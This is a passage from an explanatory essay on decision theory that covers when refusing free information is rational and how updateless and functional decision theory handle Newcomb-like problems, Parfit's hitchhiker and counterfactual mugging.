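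Schwarz calls this argument "hand-wavy" and offers two counterexamples. In one, the agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether the agent will look. If she predicted that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white box. If she predicted that the agent wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black box. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

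If the agent looks at the weather, it will become confident that she foresaw it would look, and will take the black box. If it doesn't look, it will become confident that she foresaw it wouldn't, and will take the white box. Under CDT, the agent evaluates both options by its present credences, since looking can't affect a forecast she has already made. Taking the black box is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 and taking the white box is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents not to look.

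This result comes from the agent learning that it looked, which is evidence about the forecast, rather than from the rain. Before looking, the agent knows that this evidence will change its later choice, but under CDT it can't use the evidence when deciding whether to look. An EDT agent would also decide not to look, for the simpler reason that people who look find about $1 and people who don't find about $2.

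In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has worked out which of the two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence about them, and put $1 in that one. Someone who has seen the contents offers the agent a note saying which box holds the dollar, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is true. If the agent doesn't read the note, it can take either box and be confident of finding the dollar. If it does, it will follow the note and expect 90 cents. Savage's remark that people can ignore what they have observed is little help, because after reading the note, the agent may no longer be able to tell which box it would have taken. It could protect itself by picking a box before reading the note and sticking to its choice.

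These cases suggest that Skyrms's claim was too strong. Neth notes that Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) discussed how Good's argument fails under both EDT and CDT when acts and states are not independent.

Skyrms describes a case where a CDT agent should avoid thinking too long. A demon who predicts well has put money in whichever of two boxes she expects the agent not to take. The amount is $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards either choice makes the other look better. The demon will boil the agent in oil if she catches it choosing at random. Each step of deliberation gives the agent information about its own choice, but the process might never end in a decision. Skyrms concludes that deliberation has a downside here, and that CDT can recommend picking a box at once.

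### When a rival knows that you know

Learning the truth can also hurt an agent when no predictor is involved. Wheeler presents a game from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne, which we can illustrate with a story. An investor decides whether to back a farmer or keep her money. The farmer plants one of three crops: a staple, a crop that thrives only in a wet year, or a crop that thrives only in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The table gives the investor's payoff, then the farmer's.

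| | Staple | Crop that suits the year | Crop that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor backs the farmer | $2, $2 | $0, $3 | $0, $0 |
| Investor keeps her money | $1, $0.50 | $1, $0.75 | $1, $0 |

Suppose neither the investor nor the farmer knows what the weather will be. If the investor backs the farmer, a specialised crop earns him $1.50 on average and the staple earns him $2. The staple is also better for him if she doesn't back him. She can see this, so she backs him and each gets $2.

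Now suppose a perfect forecast tells the farmer what kind of year is coming, and the investor knows he has read it. Whatever she does, he will plant the crop that suits the year, because it pays 50% more than the staple. She would get nothing by backing him, so she keeps her money. She ends up with $1 and he with 75 cents.

The farmer's loss depends on the investor knowing that he is informed. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), slides from a summer school on probability, makes the same point about Osborne's game. If the farmer read the forecast in secret, she would still back him and he would earn $3. But if she knew he could do this, she would expect him to and would keep her money. She backs him only if she thinks the chance that he has read the forecast is below one half. His ignorance therefore has to be visible to her, much as firm 1's optimism had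 to be visible to firm 2.

Savage's remark fails here for a different reason. The farmer could ignore the forecast and plant the staple, and the investor would back him if she believed he would do so. But once she had backed him, he could gain another dollar by using the forecast, so his promise to ignore it isn't credible unless something holds him to it.

Wheeler also mentions George Akerlof's study of the used-car market. Buyers know that dealers can tell good cars from bad, so they may refuse to pay the price of a good car, and the market can collapse. A warranty repairs the market by reassuring buyers, but the market could also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

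The duopoly provides another case. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) observes that a game in which both firms choose output at the same time has the same equilibria as one in which one firm chooses first and the other cannot see its choice. Each firm then earns $16. If firm 2 can see firm 1's output before choosing its own, and firm 1 knows this, the result is the same as when firm 1 visibly commits to 6 units. Firm 2's profit falls to $9, so it would pay up to $7 for a reliable way to avoid learning firm 1's output.

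### Doubting one's own response

Neth stresses the remaining assumption in Good's proof, that the agent is *certain* it will conditionalise. Even an agent that has always conditionalised may have good reason to doubt that it will next time, perhaps because psychologists have shown how often people fail to.

In his example, Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. If the first toss lands heads, she now thinks the second should have a ⅔ chance of landing heads too, and the same goes for tails. She can make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. She can also decline to bet. Without seeing the first toss she has nothing to gain by betting. If she sees it and updates correctly, she makes the small bet on the same side, worth 33 cents on average. But she thinks there is some chance, c, that she will overreact and make the large bet,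 which loses $2 on average by her present credences. (Neth supposes that she would become 90% confident. At exactly that figure the two bets look equally good to her, so her confidence needs to be slightly higher.) Seeing the toss is then worth

(1 − c) × $⅓ − c × $2

This is negative if c is above 1/7. Ann should then refuse to look, even if she would have updated correctly. Neth thinks this explains some ordinary habits, such as grading essays without seeing the students' names or not checking one's investments every day.

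Ahmed and Salow describe an agent that responds correctly to its evidence and still loses. A clock has a single hand and sixty unmarked positions, and the agent can tell at a glance where the hand is pointing only to within one position. Two tickets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, the agent sensibly buys neither. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even, so the agent's credence in "even" rises to ⅔. It buys the ticket for "even" and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

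One objection is that the agent should conclude that the position is odd, since it gets exactly this evidence only when the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow answer that an agent with such imprecise eyesight can't tell exactly which evidence it has, though philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. The example also requires the agent to give each neighbouring position a credence above 0.25, so a glance that left it 80% confident of 53 would be worth having.

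Other exceptions arise if rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices in the 1950s, which Ahmed and Salow set out using a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

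Most people prefer A to B but D to C. An expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what the last 89 tickets pay, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. Suppose someone with both preferences can learn whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, A and C become the same gamble, and B and D become the same sure million. Whether she then prefers the gamble or the million, one of her original preferences will be reversed, so she has reason to refuse the information. Ahmed and Salow say only that it is an open question whether her preferences are rational, and that Good's theorem is therefore less obvious than it looks.

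### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a replacement that is harder to doubt. They hold that a rational agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, it might program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of copper and on tails otherwise, without finding out which bet the computer placed.

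In their argument, the agent chooses from all the plans for how its act could depend on the answer. These include doing the same thing whatever the answer is, so every option it had before is still available, and its best option can't have become worse. This requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently. Good's theorem follows if looking answers a definite question and if choosing after looking is equivalent to choosing the best of these plans.

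In the clock example, "buy nothing, wherever the hand is" is on the list and is better than looking. The proposal also helps explain the open box, although Ahmed and Salow do not discuss it. Suppose an EDT agent could set a machine to choose according to the contents, and the predictor could forecast the setting with 99% accuracy. The agent could then choose "take one box, whatever is inside" and expect $990,000. An EDT agent that looks for itself can't carry out this plan and is left with a worse one, because it will want the extra $1,000 whatever it sees.

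### Paying for a less informative warning

David Lewis accused EDT of an "irrational policy of managing the news" and said it "commends the ostrich as rational". Paying to keep the box closed might seem to prove him right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think a different case makes the point better.

John's kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, they show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. The light is either red or green, and the chance of red is 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round, and he is certain that he will decide the same way each time. He now sees red and does not know which round it is.

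The effect of paying is easiest to see by imagining 200 prisoners like John, with the coin landing each way for half of them.

| | Red lights seen by those who will be tortured | Red lights seen by those who will go free | Chance of torture on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners never pay | 180 | 20 | 0.900 |
| Prisoners always pay | 189 | 29 | 0.867 |

The kidnappers torture 100 prisoners in both rows. Paying only adds red lights, and it adds proportionally more for the prisoners who will go free, so a red light becomes slightly weaker evidence of torture. EDT recommends that John pay. Even if he ends up paying twice, the lower probability of torture is worth the money to him as long as he values avoiding torture at more than about $61. CDT recommends keeping the money, since he can't change how the coin landed, and functional decision theory also recommends keeping it.

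The calculation assumes that John should count red lights as the table does. Some philosophers would say that he has learned only that he sees red at least once. On that view, the chance of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one of the lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two of his experiences are alike. All the main views then give the figures in the table. They concede that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required choices to be ratifiable, but their argument is about the usual form of the theory.

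Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT elsewhere, thinks the word "ostrich" fits only a theory that recommends tampering directly with one's beliefs, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT does not recommend this. The name matters less than the fact that John pays for something that does him no good. One-boxers can say that people who choose as they do end up richer, but people who pay in John's position end up poorer and face torture just as often.

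### Is the agent at fault?

Ann has ordinary credences and maximises expected utility, and it is still sensible for her to refuse free information. The farmer's case is clearer still, since he reasons faultlessly and would lose $1.25 by letting the investor see him read the forecast. Some writers, however, treat such refusals as a sign that a decision theory has gone wrong. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever require an agent to pay not to see free data. If it should not, they say, the only acceptable theory they know of is the standard Bayesian one with a single set of credences of a suitable kind. Wheeler similarly finds that agents who use ranges of probabilities can be worse off for learning something.

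A better test is whether the agent would still want to remain ignorant if it could commit in advance to a response. The farmer would not, because he could commit to the staple, read the forecast in public and keep his $2. Ann would be happy to see the first toss if she could rule out the large bet. An EDT agent could look into the box if it were bound to take only one box and the predictor knew about the binding. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar observation about a version of the open box in which the agent pays $1 to stop the experimenters from revealing the contents. The agent pays to prevent a later choice that it already regards as a mistake. John has no later choice to prevent and would pay even if he could bind himself to anything he liked, which does look like a fault in the theory that advises him.

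The open-box case remains in dispute because causal decision theorists will deny that refusing to look brings any benefit. Suppose the million is already there, and an EDT agent pays the full $979,000 to keep the lid closed. It then takes one box and ends up with $21,000. If it had looked and taken both boxes, it would have ended up with $1,001,000. Evidential decision theorists will answer that agents who look rarely find the million. This is the original disagreement about Newcomb's problem with a larger sum at stake, and considering the value of information does not settle it.

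### Ignorance is not false belief

None of these agents gains by believing something false. An EDT agent that leaves the lid closed and takes one box has a credence of 0.99 that the million is there, and 99% of such agents are right. If someone offers it an even-money bet of $100 that the million is there, it accepts and gains $98 on average. An agent that had looked could have gained $100 for certain by betting on what it saw. Staying ignorant therefore also has a disadvantage, because the agent can't use the information in other decisions.

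A false belief could sometimes have the same effect as not reading the forecast. Suppose the farmer reads it but wrongly thinks that such forecasts are worthless. He still plants the staple, and the investor still backs him if she knows what he thinks. He then earns the same $2. But suppose a neighbour who trusts the forecast offers him an even-money bet on the weather. A farmer who hasn't read the forecast can see that the neighbour is better informed and decline. The farmer who thinks forecasts are worthless doesn't have that reason to refuse, and if he accepts, he will lose.

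## Choosing a policy without updating

The farmer with the forecast and the EDT agent that paid to keep the box closed could each have had both the information and the money by acting on the plan they would have wanted beforehand. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent makes every choice this way.

### The rule

A UDT agent gives each policy π a value by adding up its payoffs across the possible worlds w:

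V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w)

Here P(w) is the agent's credence in w before it observes anything, and U(π, w) is its payoff in w if π is its policy. The agent picks the policy with the highest value, and when it observes e, it does whatever that policy assigns to e. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) points out that the calculation needs no input, so the agent could do it once and look up the answer afterwards.

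An ordinary agent waits until it has observed e, conditionalises, and then picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | e) × U(a, w)

The two methods usually agree. Suppose that what the agent does on observing e matters only in worlds where it observes e, and that its policy has no effect on what it observes. The value of a policy then splits into a separate part for each observation:

V(π) = Σ P(e) × [ Σ P(w | e) × U(π(e), w) ]

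Each bracket contains only one of the policy's acts, so the best policy picks, for each observation, the act that makes the bracket largest. The ordinary agent picks the same act after updating. The gambler backs horse A in rain and horse B in sunshine whether she decides in advance or waits for the weather report.

*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* applies this reasoning to natural selection. The policy with the highest expected number of offspring picks the best act given each signal, so a well-adapted animal behaves as if it had credences and conditionalised on what it saw. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among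 those left. If the first ball is red, the agent states 4/9 for the second, which is the same probability that conditionalisation gives.

The value doesn't split in this way if an act in one situation affects the payoff in another, or if the policy affects which situation the agent ends up in. Predictors can cause both. The agent then has to describe the worlds so that P(w) doesn't depend on the policy. For Newcomb's problem, the worlds could be "the predictor reads the agent correctly" and "the predictor misreads it", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01. If no such description is available, the agent has to use its credence in each world given the policy, and the dispute between evidential and causal theories returns.

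### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she will visit a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If a rescue is worth $1,000,000 and staying in the desert is worth nothing, the two policies have these payoffs:

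| | Driver reads her correctly | Driver misreads her | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in the city | $999,000 | $0 | $989,010 |
| Does not pay | $0 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Once an agent who follows CDT or EDT reaches the city, she knows that she is safe and that paying would only make her $1,000 poorer, so she keeps the money. She can foresee this in the desert, so she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave without her. A UDT agent in the city also knows that she is safe, but she pays because paying is part of the better policy.

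A false belief could have saved the hitchhiker too. If she wrongly thought the driver could have her arrested for not paying, she would pay, and her expected payoff would also be $989,010. But she would pay even a driver who believed every promise. A UDT agent would keep the $1,000, since such a driver would rescue her whatever her policy was.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this is the same problem as the one with two transparent boxes. Adding $1,000 to every payoff in the table gives the payoffs in that problem. For example, $989,010 becomes the $990,010 that an agent earns by leaving the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference may be due to how the stories are told, or to the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer. The second explanation weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for UDT,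 because most of us would feel that we owed the driver the money even if she were no good at detecting lies.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He agrees that people who do so usually end up poorer, but he rejects the idea that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well people with that pattern fare.

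### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the hitchhiker, whose life is saved, the agent who pays in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor of people's choices, says that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

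| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuses on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability r both about agents who would pay and about agents who wouldn't, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505. But once the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, paying just loses $100.

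Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that would fine it for refusing. It will never meet Omega again, and no copy of it receives the $10,000 in a parallel world.

A reader of his post suggested a more familiar version. A company has sold all but two of its $100 lottery tickets, and one of those two will win $10,000. You are out when the sellers call, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Several readers said they would pay him. Others pointed out that you will still live next to Bob, and that it isn't clear he would have withheld the winnings from a neighbour who wouldn't repay him.

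Another reader imagined an opposite being, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two but doesn't yet know which. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting the opposite being is below about 0.33. An agent that ranks policies by its credences from before the meeting keeps using that chance even after it meets Omega, so it matters how long before the meeting those credences date from. An agent whose starting credences were badly wrong may also keep doing worse because of the error.

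The LessWrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both CDT and EDT refuse Omega when it asks, though both would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. The economist Galanis defines two properties that conflict here. Dynamic consistency requires that the best plan beforehand still be best at every later stage. Consequentialism, in the sense economists use, requires that preferences after learning something not depend on past acts, lost payoffs or events that didn't happen. In ordinary problems, an agent can satisfy both by conditionalising and maximising expected utility, and Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) formally proves how dynamic consistency relates to these two rules. With Omega, the agent has to give up one of the properties, because refusing abandons the earlier plan and paying gives weight to a $10,000 prize that the agent knows it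 has lost.

### Who gets the money

Demski distinguishes two kinds of gain from ignoring what one has learned. In one kind, the agent making the choice benefits. His example is an agent with enough computing power to simulate the predictor in Newcomb's problem and so calculate what is in the opaque box. If the agent uses the answer, it will take both boxes, and a predictor who understands this will leave the opaque one empty. If it ignores the answer and takes only the opaque box, it gets the million.

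In counterfactual mugging, the gain from paying goes only to possible selves that the paying agent no longer believes exist. If 200 agents would pay on seeing tails, and the coin lands each way for half of them, the 100 who see heads collect a total of $1,000,000 and the 100 who see tails pay a total of $10,000. On average, the 200 agents end up $4,950 better off than agents who would refuse. But each agent who pays is $100 poorer than a refuser who also saw tails.

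This weakens the usual argument from riches. One-boxers can point to the million they have. The hitchhiker at the cash machine can say that she would probably be dead if she weren't the sort of person who pays, although paying no longer helps her. Someone who has just paid Omega can point only to what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. How much that counts for depends on the credence she started with.

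In a symmetrical version, the agent that pays is also the one that gains. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other side. Agents who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, and agents who always refuse get nothing. An agent that has seen the coin and reasons causally refuses on both sides. An EDT agent might pay without using UDT, because if it expects to act alike on both sides, paying now is evidence that it would also have paid on the other. So this version gives a strong reason to pay but a weaker reason to ignore the coin. It also doesn't settle Nesov's original, where refusing leaves the agent richer once the coin has landed tails.

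### Where the idea came from

Three people published or circulated closely related ideas within five months of one another. According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov's post appeared on 19 March 2009 and Dai's on 13 August. In between, the philosopher Christopher Meacham finished a draft dated 20 May. (A comment under Nesov's post reports that Joshua Von Korff had also thought of the mugging case, and that another philosopher had written about his work in 2007.)

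Dai approached the matter as a designer of AI systems. He imagined a program S that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and has to return an output. The world is a larger program that may run S, or something logically equivalent to it, in several places, such as inside a predictor that works out what S does. S computes how the larger program would turn out for each output it could return on X, and returns the best one. It never sets the probability of any world to zero, but when it sums over worlds to compare outputs, it can leave out any world that its output on X doesn't affect.

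This first version considered outputs for one input at a time, and Dai found the following year that this wasn't enough. Suppose Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each choose A or B without consulting the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose as it does, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both look equally good, so it may as well pick A, but copy 2 will reason the same way and also pick A. The remedy is to rank all four policies. "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2" earns each copy $10. The reverse policy earns the same, so both copies get paid as long as they break the tie in the same way.

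Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar rule from a philosophical debate about commitment. He defines the "committal expected utility" of a complete strategy as its expected utility calculated with the agent's initial credences, and he proposes that an agent should perform the act prescribed by the strategy with the highest committal expected utility. He leaves open whether to calculate it evidentially or causally. He also lists several things that "initial credences" might mean, including the first credences the agent ever had and the ones it ought to have with no evidence.

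Meacham expects people to ask why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. He replies that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means whatever ordinary decision theory prescribes, the objector has assumed that theory, and if it means whatever Meacham's rule prescribes, his agent is already being reasonable by its current credences. The reply is fair, but defenders of ordinary decision theory could use it equally well against him. He accepts that the two rules then have to be judged by how sensible their verdicts are, and he admits that leaving $1,000 in a transparent box is one of his rule's stranger verdicts.

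### How UDT and FDT differ

UDT specifies which credences the agent uses to rank its options, while functional decision theory (FDT) mainly specifies what depends on the agent's choice. An FDT agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output, changes everything in the imagined world that runs or models that procedure, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other.

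An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor calculates what the agent will do, but it smokes in the smoking lesion problem because a lesion makes no such calculation. A UDT agent that ranks its policies evidentially might not smoke, because it could treat the policy of smoking as evidence of the lesion. Dai's original version of UDT, which looks for programs equivalent to the agent's own program S, would smoke.

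This distinction creates a new difficulty for FDT. If a procedure outputs "one box" on some input, that output is logically necessary, so asking what would happen if it output "two boxes" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

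In practice the theories largely overlap. An FDT agent pays the driver, and it leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because the predictor modelled what the agent's procedure would output on seeing two full boxes. In the 2017 paper, the agent chooses an act for the observation it has made, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather have it choose among whole policies, which matters in some problems with several agents. Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless decision theory" also treated a choice as the output of a procedure, but its agent updates on its observations before choosing, so it refuses to pay Omega.

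### Does the agent believe anything false?

A UDT agent gives heads a weight of ½ when it ranks its policies, even after Omega has told it that the coin landed tails. If that ½ were its current credence in heads, it would be false in the looser sense, because the evidence doesn't support it.

A UDT agent can use the probability ½ to compare policies while being certain that the coin landed tails. Similarly, a homeowner who looks back on a year without a fire and asks whether her insurance was worth buying uses the chance of a fire as it stood a year ago. She doesn't believe that her house may have burned down. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the imagined outcomes that an agent compares as something like notes on scratch paper, built from its beliefs: "Hypotheticals are not themselves beliefs."

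Meacham adds that what the agent has learned still affects what it does. A strategy assigns different acts to different situations, so the agent has to know which situation it is in. For example, to follow the policy "pay on tails", the agent has to know how the coin landed.

Side bets make this easier to check. Suppose that after the coin has landed tails, a bystander offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if Omega keeps its $10,000 and loses $1,000 if Omega hands it over. Omega's forecast doesn't depend on how the agent responds to this offer, and the bystander makes it only on tails, so the policy of accepting earns $1 on tails and changes nothing on heads. The agent accepts the bet, just as someone sure that the money wasn't coming would, and then gives Omega $100.

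In one kind of case, ranking policies by earlier credences leads to more sensible bets than updating does. Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an agent in a very large universe. Each cares about the copies' total winnings and has a credence of ½ in some mathematical statement. Each checks the statement on its own calculator, which is right 99% of the time. Every copy whose calculator says "true" may take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At these odds, someone with a credence of 0.99 should refuse.

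An EDT agent that has updated has a credence of 0.99 that the statement is true. It also reasons that every copy with the same reading will choose as it does. There are 9,900 of these if the statement is true and 100 if it is false. Its total is

0.99 × $9,900 − 0.01 × $100,000 = $8,801

so it takes a terrible bet. It has counted the calculator's evidence twice, first in its credence and then in the number of copies. With the earlier credence of ½, the total is

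0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $100,000 = −$45,050

and the agent refuses. By this method it would risk at most $99 to win $1, which is exactly what a credence of 0.99 recommends. Not updating the weights hasn't stopped it from betting like someone who knows what the calculator's answer is worth.

### If beliefs are whatever guides choice

Some philosophers and economists would object that the agent can't have a credence it doesn't act on. In their view, credences are just the numbers that best explain a person's choices. If someone says she is sure the ice will hold but won't step on it, we doubt that she is sure.

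By that standard, paying Omega looks like evidence of a false belief, but no single credence explains both the payment and the bet the agent has just accepted from the bystander. If the agent thought its $100 bought a chance of $10,000, it would pay only if it put that chance above one in a hundred, when the real chance is zero. But accepting the bet makes sense only if it puts the chance below one in 1,001.

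A defender of this view could say that the agent's credences are the ones it reveals in ordinary bets, where nobody is predicting it, and that those credences are accurate. Or the defender could say that the agent has accurate credences and an unusual preference, because it cares about how it would have fared if the coin had landed heads. Suppose one of two copies of a person can give up $1 so that the other gets $2. Before learning which of them can do this, they might well agree that whoever can will. The UDT agent treats its possible selves in much the same way. One can question whether this preference is sensible, but having it isn't a mistake about the facts.

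A program that only looked up its acts in a table might have no credences, and so no false ones, but it wouldn't show that an agent can combine true beliefs with UDT. The agent that bets correctly with the bystander and then pays does show this. It uses its beliefs to work out which part of its policy applies, though it ranked the policies using other weights.

### When accurate beliefs predict a bad choice

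*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) separates belief from choice even more sharply by dividing an agent into an epistemic system, Emma, and a decision system, Dan. Emma conditionalises perfectly on her data but can never be completely sure what Dan will do.

Suppose there are ten closed boxes and Dan must take one. A predictor knows Emma's credence that he will take each box, and puts $1,000 in the lowest-numbered box to which Emma gives a credence of at most 1/10. There is always such a box, since ten credences that sum to 1 can't all be above 1/10. Emma can work out which box has the money, but she thinks there is at most a 1/10 chance that Dan will take it. So she must be at least 90% confident that he will choose badly. With n boxes, she must be at least 1 − 1/n confident of this, whatever method Dan uses to decide.

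If Emma told Dan where the money is and expected him to listen, her credence that he would take that box would rise above 1/10, and the predictor would have put the money somewhere else. Laila's classmate faces a similar problem, since he could work out that any expectation he had about her answer was wrong.

Hoang concludes that choosing the best option by one's own credences can't always work. This supports the claim that believing accurately and choosing successfully are separate achievements. Dan's failure doesn't show that Emma has made a mistake.

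But choosing a policy can only help so much in this example. If Emma's credences match the probabilities in Dan's policy, he finds the money at most one time in ten, so the best policy earns $100 on average. Now suppose Emma is almost sure that Dan will take box 2, but he always takes box 1. The predictor puts the money in box 1, so Dan gets the whole $1,000. He earns ten times as much as he would with the best policy and accurate credences, because the predictor responds to what Emma believes.

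Hoang explains that the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, because rewards in that model can't depend on how unsure the agent is about its own decision. Likewise, the driver and Omega respond to what the agent would do, not to that uncertainty, so an agent with accurate beliefs can get everything they offer by having the right policy.

### Is it just commitment?

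On a less radical interpretation, an agent that pays Omega may have committed itself earlier and now be unable to back out. Paying would then be irrational in itself, but being committed to paying would be worthwhile, much as taking the drug was for Parfit's householder. An agent could even make a single general commitment to act from now on as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. People do something similar on a small scale when they resolve in the evening to get up early and then do so even though they no longer feel like it.

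Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended ordinary decision theory along these lines in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. She will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece looks worth taking whatever she does with the others, so she takes them all. They held that this isn't a fault in her decision theory, since she would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop.

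Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle and uses a betting case to show how much it would excuse. Someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. Backing the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while backing the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever she hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet costs $1 rather than $2. She therefore loses $7 on average over the series, though everything she heard was true. Backing the Yankees whatever she heard would have won her $7 on average. The Binding Principle would excuse EDT, because an EDT agent that could bind itself before the first game would choose that policy.

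Meacham rejects this excuse. A problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, just as Death in Damascus becomes a different problem if the man can toss a coin whose result Death can't foresee. A bad result might be excusable if no rule could avoid it without binding the agent, but Meacham's own rule avoids it without any earlier promise, plan or act of will.

He acknowledges that the rule also has an awkward consequence. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at a bar if she didn't drink. Under the rule, she should go, because "go and stay sober" is the best strategy, even if she expects to drink once she is there.

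His argument against the excuse is convincing, but it doesn't prove that paying Omega is rational. A causal decision theorist can accept the blame for losing money in some problems and still deny that losing money makes a choice irrational. Binding also explains many of the same acts without changing our view of rational choice. An agent that makes the general commitment before being studied by a predictor will behave just as a UDT agent would.

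The two explanations lead to different acts when the prediction is made before any commitment, as with the forecast from the agent's DNA. A CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes in that case, while a UDT agent that ranks policies evidentially takes one. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that could rewrite its decision procedure would give up CDT for future problems but keep it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. They think a correct theory shouldn't recommend its own replacement, but some causal decision theorists accept that CDT does.

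The two also differ if the commitment can be undone. Suppose a CDT agent had known about Omega's game in advance and signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. The coin lands tails, and someone offers to cancel the contract for $50. The agent accepts, because losing $50 is better than losing $100. If Omega could foresee that offer, it would have foreseen that the agent wouldn't pay, and the contract would have been worthless. A UDT agent turns the offer down and pays the $100.

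## What choosing in advance costs

The UDT agent that pays Omega relies on the credences it had before the coin toss. If those credences were badly wrong, or if the agent overlooked something when it formed them, the policy based on them may be bad. Critics also argue that some policies require acts that nobody could sensibly perform, even when the credences are accurate.

### A policy is only as good as its prior

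An agent's prior is the set of credences it uses to rank its policies. In counterfactual mugging, if the chance of heads is h, the policy of paying is worth

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

This is positive only when h is above 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. Suppose Omega says only that it tossed a coin, and the coin actually lands heads once in 200 tosses on average. An agent whose prior puts heads at ½ expects the policy to earn $4,950, but the policy loses $49.50 on average. A CDT or EDT agent with the same mistaken prior loses nothing, because it refuses to pay once it sees tails.

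The UDT agent may be able to examine the coin before it pays. If its prior allowed for weighted coins, its policy can be "pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is weighted", and examining the coin will save it money. The philosopher William MacAskill overlooks such policies in one of his objections. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that judging her choice by the prior would make her order avocado. Demski answered in a comment that the best policy by her prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. This answers the objection completely, because the sandwich she gets now doesn't depend on what she would have ordered if she had liked avocado.

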